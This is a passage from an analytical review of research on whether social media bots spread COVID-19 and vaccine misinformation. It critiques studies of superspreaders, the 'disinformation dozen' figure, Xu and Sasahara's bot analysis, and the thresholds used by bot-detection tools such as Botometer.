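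The team describes the result as a weak level of bot amplification, of 4%. This figure is the 0.04 in the power. It is unrelated to the 4% difference between bots and humans in the March data, and it doesn't mean that bots caused 4% of the tweets. Popular websites attract more tweets from everybody, so bot and human tweets could rise together even if bots had no effect on people. They could also rise together if every bot tweet prompted ten people to post the same link. The result shows that popular websites didn't depend on bots more heavily than obscure ones did, but it doesn't show what would have happened without the bots.

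The comparison with Facebook is more informative because a bot on Twitter can't directly share anything on Facebook. If Twitter bots had been making particular websites popular, those websites should have ranked higher on Twitter than on Facebook. But Yang, Pierri and colleagues found that websites with more bot activity on Twitter did equally well on both platforms.

This is only indirect evidence, though, because the team couldn't detect bots on Facebook. Someone who ran bots to promote a website on Twitter might also have promoted it on Facebook, and people who found a link on one platform could have posted it on the other. The Facebook data also came mostly from large public pages and groups, so they don't show what ordinary users shared with their friends.

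The timing also gave little sign of a covert campaign. Links to low-credibility websites surged on Twitter and Facebook in March, but so did links to credible ones, and the ratio between them stayed fairly stable. This suggests that people were sharing more of both because they were paying attention to the pandemic. The team found groups of accounts that shared suspiciously similar sets of websites, but some were open about who they were. One group on Facebook was made up of pages for radio stations owned by Salem Media Group, a publicly traded company. The researchers concluded that the infodemic was "an overt, rather than a covert, phenomenon".

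### What Twitter users were likely to see

Most studies counted what accounts posted, but *Limited role of bots in spreading vaccine-critical information* (2020) estimated what people saw. A team led by Adam Dunn of the University of Sydney chose 53,188 active Twitter users in the United States and identified the accounts they followed. The team matched those accounts with 21 million tweets about vaccines, posted between January 2017 and December 2019, to work out which tweets could have reached each user.

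The median user could have seen 757 tweets about vaccines over those three years. Of these, 27 were critical of vaccines, and none came from a bot. Only 4.5% of users retweeted a vaccine-critical tweet, and 2.1% retweeted a bot's tweet about vaccines.

In *Do Twitter bots spread vaccine misinformation?*, Dunn (2020) objects, like Nyhan, that counting posts doesn't show what people saw. He also suspects that researchers like these counts because they make it convenient to blame outsiders, such as foreign governments, when most of those who pass on misinformation are "just people". More recently, The Skeptic's *Don't blame Russian bots for conspiracy theories on social media* (2026) also attributes conspiracy theories to the people who believe them, though it offers a psychological argument and no data on bots.

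Although the median was zero, at least a quarter of the users could have seen 12 or more tweets from bots. For 5.8% of users, vaccine-critical tweets made up most of what they could have seen about vaccines. Of that group, 35% retweeted a vaccine-critical tweet and 8.8% retweeted a bot. Bots might therefore have mattered to a small group of committed vaccine sceptics while most users never encountered them. The study also couldn't show whether users had read a tweet or scrolled past it, and it didn't count tweets that they found by searching for a hashtag.

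Dunn draws a stronger conclusion than these results support. In the University of Sydney's *Influence of bots on spreading vaccine information* (2020), he says that bots "play little to no role in shaping vaccine discourse" among American users. But he measured only what could have reached those users directly, and bots might also shape a debate by influencing a journalist or politician whom many people follow. The data also end just before the pandemic, so they can't show whether bots became more visible in 2020.

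Two studies of the vaccine debate during the pandemic partly fill this gap, although neither measured what people saw. *Not just conspiracy theories*, published in September 2020, examined 2,000 of the top accounts in tweets about vaccines. Of these, 45% opposed vaccination and 24% supported it. Most had Botometer scores below 0.2, and scores didn't differ significantly between the two sides. With a threshold of 0.43, about 17% of the accounts with complete data were likely bots.

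*Social-Cyber Maneuvers During the COVID-19 Vaccine Initial Rollout* (2022) used Bot-hunter and found more bots on the anti-vaccine side, but only 15 or 16 of the top 100 anti-vaccine spreaders were bots in the two periods before the rollout, and only four were afterwards. The paper suggests that the number fell because Twitter introduced a policy against vaccine misinformation in December 2020. All of these counts are strikingly low given that Bot-hunter labels accounts as bots quite freely.

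### Public figures and superspreaders

Prominent people are one possible explanation, other than bots, for how misinformation became popular. In the Reuters Institute's sample of 225 false or misleading claims from early 2020, politicians, celebrities and other public figures produced or spread 20% of the claims, but those claims drew 69% of the likes, shares and other engagement on social media. Examples included false statements by Donald Trump and posts by an American technology entrepreneur.

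The 69% comes from a small number of cases. The institute could get engagement data for only 145 items, and about 22 of these (roughly 15%) involved public figures, so a few extremely popular posts could account for most of the total. Fact-checkers may also be more likely to check a president than an unknown person, which would inflate public figures' share of the claims. Some of the engagement may also have come from bots, because the institute didn't check which accounts were responsible.

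Shahi, Dirkson and Majchrzak (2020), in *An Exploratory Study of COVID-19 Misinformation on Twitter*, also found that some verified accounts wrote or retweeted claims that fact-checkers had rejected. Yang, Pierri and colleagues found that 1.9% of the Twitter accounts that posted original tweets with low-credibility links were verified, and that these accounts received almost 40% of the retweets. On Facebook, verified pages and groups were 4.5% of the total and received almost 70% of the reshares.

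Many of these accounts belonged to the websites themselves. The team looked at 23 websites that were popular on both platforms, 21 of which had an official Twitter account. For 16 of those 21, the official account drew more retweets for the website's articles than any other account. For example, @gatewaypundit received about 20% of the retweets of links to The Gateway Pundit, and the rest went to 10,410 other accounts.

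These accounts had known owners, but some may have posted headlines automatically, as many news feeds do. The retweets of verified accounts are therefore better evidence against covert bots than against automation in general.

DeVerna, Aiyappa and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying and characterizing superspreaders of low-credibility content on Twitter*, tested bot scores more directly. They defined superspreaders as accounts that introduce low-credibility content which then spreads widely, and asked whether these accounts could be identified in advance. They used a 10% sample of tweets from January to October 2020 and kept those that linked to any of 738 low-credibility websites. Many of these tweets had nothing to do with COVID-19, because the sample wasn't limited by subject.

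Using data from January and February, the team ranked 47,012 accounts in four ways: by number of followers, by bot score, by the number of retweets received for low-credibility links, and by h-index, a measure usually applied to academic papers. An account has an h-index of 20 if it posted at least 20 tweets with low-credibility links that each received at least 20 retweets. An account with one viral tweet has an h-index of only 1, so the measure identifies accounts that repeatedly post widely retweeted low-credibility links.

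They then deleted accounts from the March to October retweet network one at a time, starting at the top of each ranking, and calculated the proportion of low-credibility retweets left after each deletion. Deleting the top ten accounts by h-index removed 34.6% of these retweets, and deleting the top ten by earlier retweets removed 34.3%. The best possible choice of ten accounts, made with perfect knowledge of the later period, would have removed 38.1%. Deleting the top 1,000 removed between 73% and 78%.

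The bot score did worst, with most of the retweets remaining even after the team had deleted more than 2,000 of the most bot-like accounts. This is good evidence that bots rarely wrote the tweets that spread widely. It doesn't show what banning the superspreaders would have achieved, because other people might have posted the same links.

The researchers then tried to establish who the superspreaders were, using the 250 top accounts on the two successful measures. By then, 128 of the accounts had disappeared, including 111 that Twitter had suspended. The team couldn't classify the missing accounts, which might have included some bots. Of the 104 active accounts they classified, 54 were political, mostly anonymous partisans but also well-known pundits and Donald Trump Jr. Another 19 belonged to media outlets or people connected with them. The list also included the television host Sean Hannity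 and Children's Health Defense, an anti-vaccine organisation chaired by Robert F. Kennedy Jr, who later became the US health secretary.

More surprisingly, it included the official accounts of both the Democratic and Republican parties. This is probably because both measures reward popularity, so a very popular account can qualify as a superspreader without often linking to unreliable websites. Among accounts that were still active, low-credibility websites typically made up 7% of the links shared by those chosen by h-index and 3% of the links shared by those chosen by retweets.

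Misinformation about COVID-19 vaccines was similarly concentrated the following year. *One Year of COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation on Twitter* (Pierri, DeVerna and colleagues, 2023) studied 294 million tweets from 2021. On a typical day, verified accounts were less than 6% of the accounts posting low-credibility links but received about 34% of the retweets. Kennedy alone received 13.4% of the retweets over the year, more than three times as many as anyone else.

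The same study found that bots leaned slightly towards misinformation. The average bot score was typically 0.25 for tweets with low-credibility links and 0.22 for all tweets about vaccines. The difference was statistically significant, but even a small difference would be in a sample of almost 300 million tweets.

### The "disinformation dozen"

The best-known statistic about prominent spreaders is much less reliable. In March 2021 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, reported that twelve anti-vaccine activists, whom it called the "disinformation dozen", were responsible for up to 65% of anti-vaccine content on Facebook and Twitter. They included Kennedy and Joseph Mercola, an alternative-medicine entrepreneur.

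The group had combined two quite different samples. For Facebook, it collected 483 links from 30 anti-vaccine groups and counted how often people had shared each link anywhere on the platform. For Twitter, it searched for anti-vaccine phrases and counted the tweets that named one of the twelve or linked to their websites. Adding its figures together gives the 65%:

| Sample | Posts or shares | Attributed to the twelve | Proportion |
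|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 689,404 | 503,896 | 73.1% |
| Twitter | 123,494 | 21,351 | 17.3% |
| Both | 812,898 | 525,247 | 64.6% |

Facebook supplied 85% of the combined sample, so the total mostly reflects Facebook. On Twitter the proportion was only about 17%, and even that included tweets by other people that mentioned one of the twelve. The Facebook figure also depends on which groups the researchers chose. If members of those groups particularly liked Mercola's articles, the sample would exaggerate his importance elsewhere.

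Facebook's vice president of content policy replied in August 2021 that there was no evidence for the 73% figure (Bickert, 2021, *How We're Taking Action Against Vaccine Misinformation Superspreaders*). She objected that the 30 groups were "in no way representative" and that the CCDH hadn't explained how it chose them. According to Facebook, the twelve accounted for only about 0.05% of views of vaccine-related content.

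The two figures could both be correct because they measure different things. The CCDH used shares of anti-vaccine links, while Facebook used views of everything about vaccines, including accurate posts. Suppose posts about vaccines received a million views, 1,000 of those views were of anti-vaccine posts, and the twelve accounted for 500 of the 1,000. They would then have half of the anti-vaccine views but only 0.05% of all views. To settle the dispute, Facebook would have had to publish how many views anti-vaccine posts received. Tech Policy Press' *Fact-Checking Facebook's Latest Disinformation Campaign* pointed out that the company's executives had refused to support a project to find out how many people had seen COVID-19 misinformation.

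The CCDH (2021) repeated the 65% figure to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives in November, despite the criticism. *The Disinformation Dozen* (Nogara, Vishnuprasad and colleagues, 2022) then described the twelve as responsible for 65% of COVID-19 misinformation on social media, a much broader claim than the original. The paper's own analysis did find that the twelve were primary sources of information on Twitter. There is good evidence that a few people were very influential, but Kennedy's 13.4% of retweets is a better guide to their influence on Twitter than the CCDH's 65%.

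### Why a minority of posts could still matter

People who think bots were important can accept almost all of these findings. *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots* (2018) argued before the pandemic that bots posting early may bring a claim to the attention of people with many followers. It also found that most low-credibility articles went unnoticed while a few went viral. A few well-timed bot tweets could therefore matter more than their number suggests.

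Bots could also make a claim look popular. Someone may take a post about 5G more seriously if it has 500 retweets than if it has 50, without knowing how many of the extra 450 came from bots. That person might then retweet the post because of the bots, and researchers would correctly count the retweet as human.

The superspreader studies are particularly weak evidence against the possibility that bots amplified misinformation from popular accounts. Twitter's data attribute retweets to the original author, so a thousand bot retweets of Hannity would have counted towards Hannity's influence. DeVerna and colleagues acknowledge that bots may have exposed well-known accounts to misinformation or increased its audience by retweeting it. They studied who wrote the popular tweets and left the question of which accounts amplified them to future research.

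## The view that bots followed and boosted human influencers

A third view is that people with large followings supplied the misinformation and bots retweeted them. This would explain why accounts with high bot scores mostly pass on other people's tweets, as Ferrara found, and rarely write the tweets that go viral, as DeVerna and colleagues found. Retweeting famous accounts is also a plausible use of a simple program, since it requires no writing and no followers.

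Xu and Sasahara (2021) make the most detailed case for this view in *Characterizing the roles of bots on Twitter during the COVID-19 infodemic*. They examined whom bots retweeted, when, and what content they shared, and concluded that the role of bots was "non-negligible". Their measurements are useful, but several can't support the conclusions they drew from them.

### Four classes of account

Xu and Sasahara used six search terms, including "coronavirus" and "covid19", to collect 279.5 million English-language tweets posted between 20 February and 31 May 2020. They then selected tweets about 5G and Bill Gates, both subjects of conspiracy theories, and about the WHO and Donald Trump for comparison. Xu reused the data in a doctoral dissertation, *Analysis of the COVID-19 Infodemic Using Networks and Machine Learning*, and reported that 82.8% of the full collection were retweets.

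The researchers sorted accounts by the websites they shared. For unreliable sites, they started with 1,143 web domains from two existing lists and kept the 893 that still responded. Their list of credible sites had only 32 entries, made up of 30 news outlets and the journals *Nature* and *Science*. An account was "non-credible" on a topic if it had shared at least one link to the 893 sites and none to the 32, and "credible" if the reverse was true. Because this was done separately for each topic, the same person could be non-credible on 5G and credible on Bill Gates. Someone who retweeted one link about 5G from an unreliable site would be non-credible on that topic, even if everything else they shared came from a respectable local newspaper that was on neither list. If they had also shared one article from a listed credible outlet, they would have been left out of the comparison.

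Xu and Sasahara also divided accounts into bots and humans, which produced four classes: credible humans, non-credible humans, credible bots and non-credible bots. This table gives the size of each topic and the percentage of labelled accounts that were bots of each kind:

| Topic | Accounts | Tweets | Credible bots | Non-credible bots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHO | 88,719 | 128,016 | 19.7% | 3.8% |
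| Trump | 1,125,251 | 5,631,459 | 23.5% | 3.2% |
| 5G | 67,523 | 97,638 | 8.82% | 1.62% |
| Bill Gates | 94,584 | 138,042 | 18.0% | 5.95% |

The tweets in the table add up to about 6 million, 94% of them about Trump. The article's text gives a total of 37.2 million for the four topics and doesn't explain the difference.

Xu reports that the Trump topic had 5,400 credible bots and 694 non-credible ones. If those are 23.5% and 3.2% of the labelled accounts, only about 22,000 or 23,000 accounts were labelled, or 2% of the 1.1 million in the network. The other 98% presumably shared no links to listed sites, shared links to both credible and non-credible ones, or had no bot score. If a similar proportion of accounts was labelled for 5G, that topic had only about 20 non-credible bots.

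### The threshold

Xu and Sasahara identified bots using Botometer's complete automation probability, which is meant to be the probability that an account is automated. Users very often mistook Botometer's ordinary bot score for this probability, as Yang, Varol and colleagues (2023) recall in *Social Bots*, but that score is the fraction of the tool's decision trees that classify an account as a bot. The complete automation probability combines the bot score with an assumed share of bots among accounts, which *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* gives as 15%.

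Xu and Sasahara counted an account as a bot if this probability was at least 0.54, so an account at the threshold was only slightly more likely than not to be one. They chose 0.54 "after multiple trials of analyses", but they don't explain why it was better than 0.5 or 0.6, or say whether other values would have changed their results. *Social bots sour activist sentiment without eroding engagement* (2024) used a more cautious rule, classing accounts above 0.65 as bots, those below 0.5 as humans and those in between as unknown.

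The threshold also produced a surprisingly large share of bots. *Experts and authorities receive disproportionate attention on Twitter during the COVID-19 crisis* (2020) used a threshold of 0.25, which should catch more accounts, but found that only 3.3% of a sample of 5,000 were likely bots. Xu and Sasahara's figures add up to between 10% and 27%, depending on the topic. The samples differed, and accounts that share links to news sites may be unusually likely to be automated feeds, but the gap is large enough that the classification needed a good independent check.

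The check they describe doesn't serve this purpose. They gave two people 200 accounts, half above the threshold and half below, and asked each person to decide which were bots. Cohen's kappa, which measures how often two people agree beyond what chance would produce, was 0.68. If each person had called half of the accounts bots, they would have agreed on 84% of the accounts and disagreed on the other 32.

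Xu and Sasahara took this as evidence that their threshold was reliable, but kappa measures how well the two people agreed with each other, not with Botometer. If both had judged the same 80 of the 100 supposed bots to be human, and all of the supposed humans to be human, their kappa would have been a perfect 1, even though the threshold had mislabeled 80 humans as bots. To validate the threshold, Xu and Sasahara needed to report how often the two people agreed with it. A similar check of the credible and non-credible labels, with a kappa of 0.70, has the same flaw.

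### Two clusters in each network

Xu and Sasahara drew a retweet network for each topic, and each network seemed to divide into two dense clusters with few links between them. In the WHO network, one cluster included Reuters, CNN and the Washington Post, while the other included The Gateway Pundit and The Daily Caller, a right-wing American website. In the 5G network, one cluster included the WHO and BBC World. The other included British conspiracy theorist David Icke and UK Independence Party politician David Kurten, the two most retweeted users on the topic. Non-credible bots were more common in the clusters with Icke or The Daily Caller, and credible bots were more common in those with mainstream news.

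Some of this separation results from how Xu and Sasahara chose the accounts. They counted an account as credible only if it had never retweeted a link on that topic to a site listed as unreliable. Accounts that shared both kinds of site, which would have connected the clusters, were in neither group. The drawings also leave out ordinary human users, showing only bots and a selection of popular accounts, and Xu and Sasahara give no number for how separate the clusters were. Earlier research on the 2010 American midterm elections found left-wing and right-wing clusters in retweets, so the division is probably real, but the method makes it look sharper than it was.

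Credible bots outnumbered non-credible ones on every topic, by about three to one for Bill Gates and seven to one for Trump. This counts against the view that bots mainly spread misinformation. However, it doesn't show whether bots were more or less reliable than humans, because Xu and Sasahara don't give the human percentages. On Bill Gates, for example, bots would be much less reliable than humans if the human ratio were 20 to one, but more reliable if it were two to one.

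Bots also attracted fewer retweets than humans did. On all four topics, they had a lower average indegree, and indegree tended to fall as the probability of automation rose. This fits the idea that bots weren't leading the conversation, but indegree doesn't measure how much an account amplifies others, so a bot that only retweets Sean Hannity has an indegree of zero however often it does so.

A few bots were exceptions and drew as many retweets as popular human accounts. Xu and Sasahara describe these bots as "equally influential as humans" and use them to argue that the effects of bots were not negligible. But some of the descriptions could easily fit people. One account retweeted posts about history and politics in at least three languages, another opposed lockdowns, and a third was enthusiastic about self-driving cars. Even if these accounts were bots, they are poor examples of bots boosting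 human influencers, since other users were retweeting them.

Non-credible bots had a significantly higher average indegree than credible bots (p = 0.00047). A few heavily retweeted accounts can greatly raise an average like this when most accounts receive hardly any retweets.

### "Parasitic" bots

Xu and Sasahara call non-credible bots "parasitic" because they attached themselves to accounts that already had an audience. To study this, they combined the topics into one smaller network and picked out 31 accounts belonging to media outlets and celebrities, 19 credible and 12 non-credible. They then sorted these accounts by which kinds of bot had retweeted them. These are some of the results, with indegree as the measure of retweets:

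| Kind of bot that retweeted the account | Examples |
|---|---|
| Non-credible only | The Daily Caller (84) |
| Both | The Washington Post (205), Donald Trump Jr (61), Donald Trump (199 from credible bots, 29 from non-credible bots) |
| Credible only | Hillary Clinton (267), Kimberley Strassel (155) |

The Daily Caller is the clearest example of the pattern, and almost the only one among the five leading accounts that only non-credible bots retweeted. The other four had much smaller indegrees, and one belonged to a Nigerian newspaper.

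Most of The Daily Caller's retweets probably came from people. In the Bill Gates network alone, 336 humans retweeted it, 294 of them non-credible. Even if all 84 links from bots had come from that topic, humans would have accounted for 80% of the total.

Credible bots treated the Washington Post in much the same way. People also tend to retweet famous accounts, so a preference for them doesn't distinguish bots from humans. To show that bots were especially parasitic, Xu and Sasahara would have to compare the share of retweets that bots and people each gave to influencers. They can't do this because their analysis starts with prominent accounts and leaves out the rest.

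Xu lists the ten accounts that non-credible bots retweeted most on each topic. The lists include right-wing celebrities, but many of the accounts were obscure. On Bill Gates, the top account was @EyesOnQ, whose name alludes to QAnon, and The Daily Caller was only ninth. On Trump, the sixth most retweeted account was one that Xu and Sasahara had classed as a non-credible bot.

Xu and Sasahara's results for Trump's own account contradict each other. They write that mostly non-credible bots retweeted @realDonaldTrump in the Trump network, and they call this a notable finding. But in the combined network he received almost seven times as many links from credible bots as from non-credible ones, partly because there were so many more credible bots. Dividing those links by the bot totals for the Trump topic gives about 37 links per 1,000 credible bots and 42 per 1,000 non-credible bots. This comparison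 is rough because the links come from the combined network, but it gives little reason to think that non-credible bots retweeted him disproportionately. He ranked fifth among the accounts each group retweeted most.

Kimberley Strassel, a conservative columnist at the Wall Street Journal, presents a similar problem. In the WHO network, Xu and Sasahara place her in the non-credible cluster, surrounded by non-credible bots. In the combined network, only credible bots retweeted her. On the WHO topic, credible bots and credible humans also retweeted her more than any other account, and they shared the Wall Street Journal's website more than any other. Her position makes more sense if the clusters reflected political views as well as the reliability of the websites.

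The indegrees in the combined network may not be counts of distinct accounts. Xu and Sasahara give the network's size as 211, yet Clinton's indegree is 267. The figures may include repeated retweets by the same bot, in which case one bot could be responsible for much of The Daily Caller's indegree of 84.

Xu and Sasahara speculate that bots targeted influential accounts to gain "amplification from prestigious accounts". It isn't clear how retweeting would achieve this, since a retweet mainly helps the person who wrote the tweet. The bot would benefit only if the celebrity noticed the bot and retweeted it, or if the celebrity's followers came across it. Xu and Sasahara studied only retweets, and in the Bill Gates network they found no mutual retweets between the bots and the popular accounts they had labelled. Replies and mentions seem a better way to get a celebrity's attention. *A new sociology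 of humans and machines* (2024), a review of research on interactions between people and machines, describes bots using them for this purpose.

A simpler explanation is that the people running these accounts agreed with The Daily Caller. An admirer of the site would produce exactly this pattern by setting up a program to retweet it, or by retweeting it all day by hand. Calling the accounts "parasitic" implies a strategy, for which there is no direct evidence.

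### Daily activity

Xu and Sasahara reasoned that if non-credible bots were amplifying misinformation, they should be active at the same times as non-credible humans. They counted each group's daily retweets and calculated the Pearson correlation between the two sets of counts. This correlation is 1 when the counts rise and fall in perfect proportion and 0 when they have no straight-line relationship.

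| Topic | Non-credible bots and non-credible humans | Non-credible bots and credible humans |
|---|---|---|
| WHO | 0.84 | 0.15 |
| Trump | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| 5G | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| Bill Gates | 0.91 | 0.04 |

When non-credible bots were busy tweeting about the WHO or Bill Gates, people who shared the same sort of website were usually busy with that topic too. The bots' activity had no clear relationship with that of people who shared mainstream news, since neither estimate (0.15 and 0.04) is statistically distinguishable from zero. This is evidence against the idea that bots keep pushing a story on days when the people who might believe it are talking about something else.

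This view can be reconciled with Ferrara's finding that conspiracy phrases from high-scoring accounts peaked while low-scoring accounts were less active. His low-scoring group consisted largely of established accounts that reported on public health, so it resembled Xu and Sasahara's credible humans. Bots could easily have been active at different times from those people but at the same times as readers of The Gateway Pundit.

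The other two topics support the argument less well. Everybody seems to have tweeted about Trump on the same days, presumably in response to the same news. For 5G, both correlations are modest, and the gap between them could be due to chance, especially if it depends on about 20 bots and only 102 days.

A same-day correlation also can't show whether bots or humans retweeted first. Suppose that bots post 10, 40 and 20 retweets on three successive days, while humans post 100, 400 and 200. The correlation is 1 whether the bots retweet before the humans each day or after them. It doesn't show that either group influenced the other, since a new article about Bill Gates could prompt both to post independently.

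The way Xu and Sasahara selected the groups makes this more likely. Every account in both non-credible groups had shared at least one of the same 893 sites, so a popular story on one of those sites would tend to increase both groups' retweets. Xu and Sasahara don't report the correlation between non-credible humans and credible humans. If it was also close to zero for Bill Gates, the low figure for bots reflects a difference between two audiences rather than anything specific to automation.

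Xu and Sasahara at first write cautiously that the correlations "partially" support their assumption. Later they write that non-credible bots "follow" non-credible humans, which could mean that the bots behave like those humans or that they act after them. Xu clearly means the second, concluding that bots tend to follow humans instead of leading them. That may be true, but these correlations use only daily totals, and researchers would need the times of individual retweets to show it.

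### Words, websites and accounts in common

The retweets themselves contained little text, so Xu and Sasahara analysed the articles to which they linked. They scored the importance of each noun with a standard formula called TF-IDF, which favours words that appear often but in only some of the documents:

importance = TF × ln(N / d)

TF is the number of times the word appears, N is the number of articles, and d is the number of articles that contain the word. A word that appears in every article scores zero, because the logarithm of 1 is zero.

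They then compared the word's score in articles that credible accounts had shared (C) with its score in articles that non-credible accounts had shared (NC). For this they used the laterality index:

LI = (C − NC) / (C + NC)

The index runs from −1, for a word that matters only in the non-credible articles, to +1, for a word that matters only in the credible ones.

For example, suppose each group shared 100 articles about 5G. In the non-credible set, "radiation" appears 20 times across 10 articles, so its score is 20 × ln(10), or about 46. In the credible set, it appears five times across four articles, so its score is 5 × ln(25), or about 16. The laterality index is (16 − 46) / (16 + 46), or about −0.48, so the word is characteristic of the non-credible articles.

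The index doesn't show how important a word is overall, because scores of 1 and 3 produce the same index (−0.5) as scores of 100 and 300. It can also mislead if one group shared far more articles than the other, because TF is a simple count and ordinary words will appear more often in a larger collection.

In the articles about 5G, "Wuhan", "China" and "Chinese" were characteristic of the non-credible side, for bots and humans alike. One of these articles claimed that the "China Coronavirus 5G Connection" was important for understanding the outbreak. "Conspiracy" was characteristic of the credible side, where accounts shared articles explaining why the theory was wrong. This distinction helps separate people spreading the theory from people rebutting it, which is an advantage over studies that only count tweets containing "5G".

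Xu and Sasahara then compared bots and humans within each side. They calculated the percentage of important words the two groups shared, and counted how many of each group's ten most retweeted websites and accounts were the same.

| Topic | Side | Words in common | Websites in common (out of 10) | Accounts in common (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHO | Non-credible | 57% | 6 | 8 |
| WHO | Credible | 73% | 8 | 6 |
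| Trump | Non-credible | 90% | 10 | 7 |
| Trump | Credible | 93% | 8 | 7 |
| 5G | Non-credible | 50% | 3 | 5 |
| 5G | Credible | 70% | 9 | 4 |
| Bill Gates | Non-credible | 30% | 6 | 7 |
| Bill Gates | Credible | 40% | 8 | 7 |

The 4 for credible accounts on 5G should be 5, according to the lists on which it is based, but this makes little difference.

Xu and Sasahara argue that these similarities support the view that non-credible bots were amplifying non-credible humans. However, they had selected the accounts in both groups for sharing sites from the same list and avoiding the same 32 outlets, so some similarity was inevitable. The list had 893 sites, so the overlap didn't have to reach ten websites out of ten, as it did for Trump. But two groups of people selected in the same way would probably also have had many favourite sites in common.

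The credible groups weaken the argument further. Credible bots and humans had more words in common than non-credible bots and humans on all four topics, and more websites in common on three. If similarity meant that bots were amplifying people, they would have been amplifying people who shared mainstream news at least as much.

One of Xu's practical suggestions has the same circularity. Xu suggests that the more often non-credible bots retweet an article, the more likely it is to be misinformation. But non-credible bots are defined as accounts that shared links to listed sites, so this test would partly flag articles from sites already on the list.

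Xu's lists of popular accounts and websites also show that the labels are a poor guide to what somebody believed. In the Bill Gates topic, @EyesOnQ was one of the three most retweeted accounts in all four groups, including credible humans and credible bots. NewsPunch, a site notorious for invented stories, was eighth among the websites that credible humans shared on that topic. Accounts that shared anything from the list of unreliable sites couldn't be labelled credible, so NewsPunch must have been missing from that list, unless Xu and Sasahara applied their rule inconsistently.

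The study probably also classed some accurate content as non-credible. CoronaVirus.gov, the American government's information site, was among the ten sites that non-credible bots and humans shared most on the Trump topic. Donald Trump Jr's most popular article in the combined network was the Daily Caller's "Chinese Government Finally Acknowledges Underreporting Coronavirus Cases", which counts as non-credible even if the story was accurate.

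### Coordination and amplification

Xu and Sasahara say they found no evidence of coordinated action by bots, though their talk of "weaponized" bots and propaganda could easily give the opposite impression. Their finding isn't strong evidence that the bots acted independently. Xu's dissertation says of the same data that the way bots worked together was "not investigated", and none of the methods in the article would be good at detecting coordination. Yang and colleagues explain in their later chapter that coordinated accounts often look normal when researchers inspect them one at a time, so researchers usually find them by measuring how similar accounts are to each other and looking for suspicious groups.

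The claim that bots amplified people's misinformation is also an inference. Xu and Sasahara show that some likely bots retweeted popular accounts, but not that anyone saw those retweets. A measure called retweet pervasiveness could help test the claim. It is the share of humans' retweets that are of bots' tweets, and *A multidisciplinary framework for deconstructing bots' pluripotency in dualistic antagonism* (2024) applied it to tweets about the war in Ukraine.

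Xu and Sasahara don't report this figure, and it would miss the kind of amplification they have in mind, because Twitter credits every retweet to the original author in its data. A bot that only retweets other people would have a retweet pervasiveness of zero however many people it reached, so the third view is unusually hard to test with retweet data.

A modest version of the view remains plausible. Likely bots that shared unreliable sites tended to post on the same days as people who shared them, on three of the four topics, and they often retweeted the same accounts. Other users mostly ignored the bots' own tweets. We would expect all of this if bots were following and boosting human influencers, but also if they were just part of the same audience.

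The political part of this argument has weaker support. Xu and Sasahara emphasise bots around right-wing media and celebrities, but *Comparative analysis of social bots and humans during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Chang and Ferrara, 2022) found conservative bots "surprisingly absent" compared with earlier research on political discussions. It also found that conservative bots and humans tweeted disproportionately about the Bill Gates conspiracy theory, while the 5G theory attracted both sides.

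Xu also makes the much stronger claim that QAnon could not have become a major threat during the pandemic without help from bots. About a quarter of the QAnon users in the dissertation were likely bots. But Xu reports that the number of bots in the pro-QAnon cluster fell while the range of QAnon topics grew, and suggests that removing malicious accounts might not be enough to stop QAnon. If QAnon kept expanding as the number of bots fell, it probably didn't depend on them very much.

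## Whether the accounts called bots were really automated

Almost all findings about bots in the pandemic depend on software that estimates which accounts are automated. If the software often wrongly labels people as bots, many of Ferrara's high-scoring accounts may have belonged to QAnon supporters who posted a lot. If it often misses bots, people may have posted less of the misinformation than the Indiana researchers thought.

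### How the tools score an account

Early versions of Botometer measured over 1,000 features of each account, according to the 2023 chapter by Yang and colleagues, who built the tool. The bot score comes from a "random forest" of decision trees. Each tree uses a series of yes-or-no tests on the features to classify the account as a bot or not. If 70 trees out of 100 classify it as a bot, its raw score is 0.7.

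Version 4, released in 2020, has separate forests for different kinds of bot, because the kinds have little in common. For example, old-fashioned spam bots use a lot of adjectives to sell things, while fake followers follow many accounts and have few followers of their own. The score comes from the forest with the clearest result.

Botometer is slow because it has to fetch an account's 200 most recent tweets and recent tweets that mention the account. Twitter's limits allowed a researcher to check 43,200 accounts a day with one access key, so the million accounts in Ferrara's sample would have taken 24 days. *Scalable and Generalizable Social Bot Detection through Data Selection* (Yang, Varol and colleagues, 2019) introduced the faster tool that became BotometerLite. It needs only 20 features from the profile attached to each tweet, including the number of followers, the average number of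 tweets per hour since the account opened, and whether the username looks like a random string.

Carnegie Mellon's Bot-hunter also learns from labelled accounts. It has several models for different amounts of data, so a researcher can run a quick model on a whole conversation and a more thorough one on a few accounts.

### Choosing a threshold

None of these tools sets the score at which an account counts as a bot. *Public Opinion Manipulation on Social Media*, a study of bots in the pandemic, describes 0.5 as the most common threshold and uses it. *Social Bots’ Sentiment Engagement in Health Emergencies* and *Social Bots’ Involvement in the COVID-19 Vaccine Discussions on Twitter* also use 0.5, citing earlier studies to justify the choice. Other researchers have used 0.75 or 0.8, and Ferrara avoided a threshold by comparing the highest-scoring tenth of accounts with the lowest-scoring tenth.

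No single bot-score threshold is correct for every purpose. When BotometerLite's developers tested it on accounts like those in its training data, a threshold of 0.48 gave the best balance between detecting bots and not mislabeling humans. On unfamiliar accounts, the best threshold was 0.32.

These are some of the resulting estimates:

| Accounts | Tool | Threshold | Counted as bots |
|---|---|---|---|
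| Carley's early pandemic data | Bot-hunter | 0.5 | 45% |
| Huang and Carley's English-speaking users | Bot-hunter | 0.6 | 28.6% |
| Xu and Sasahara's labelled accounts, by topic | Botometer's complete automation probability | 0.54 | 10% to 27% |
| Top accounts tweeting about vaccines in *Not just conspiracy theories* | Botometer | 0.43 | 17% |
| Accounts sharing outside links in March 2020 | BotometerLite | 0.5 | 11.7% |
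| Accounts tweeting about vaccines, 2017 to 2019, in *Limited role of bots* | Botometer | 0.5 | 3.9% |

Raising the threshold within a single study can only lower the share of accounts classified as bots. But the threshold explains very little of the variation across these studies, since three of them used 0.5 and got 45%, 11.7% and 3.9%. Differences in tools and samples must also contribute. *Deterrence Effects of Social Media Interventions on Health Misinformation Dissemination* cites an even wider range of estimates, from 0.86% to 45%. It credits the lower figure to Egli and colleagues (2021) and the higher one, apparently the Carnegie Mellon figure, to Young (2020).

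Botometer's complete automation probability doesn't get around this problem, because it depends on the assumption that 15% of accounts are bots:

probability of being a bot = 0.15 × b / (0.15 × b + 0.85 × h)

Here b is how common the account's score is among known bots, and h is how common it is among known humans.

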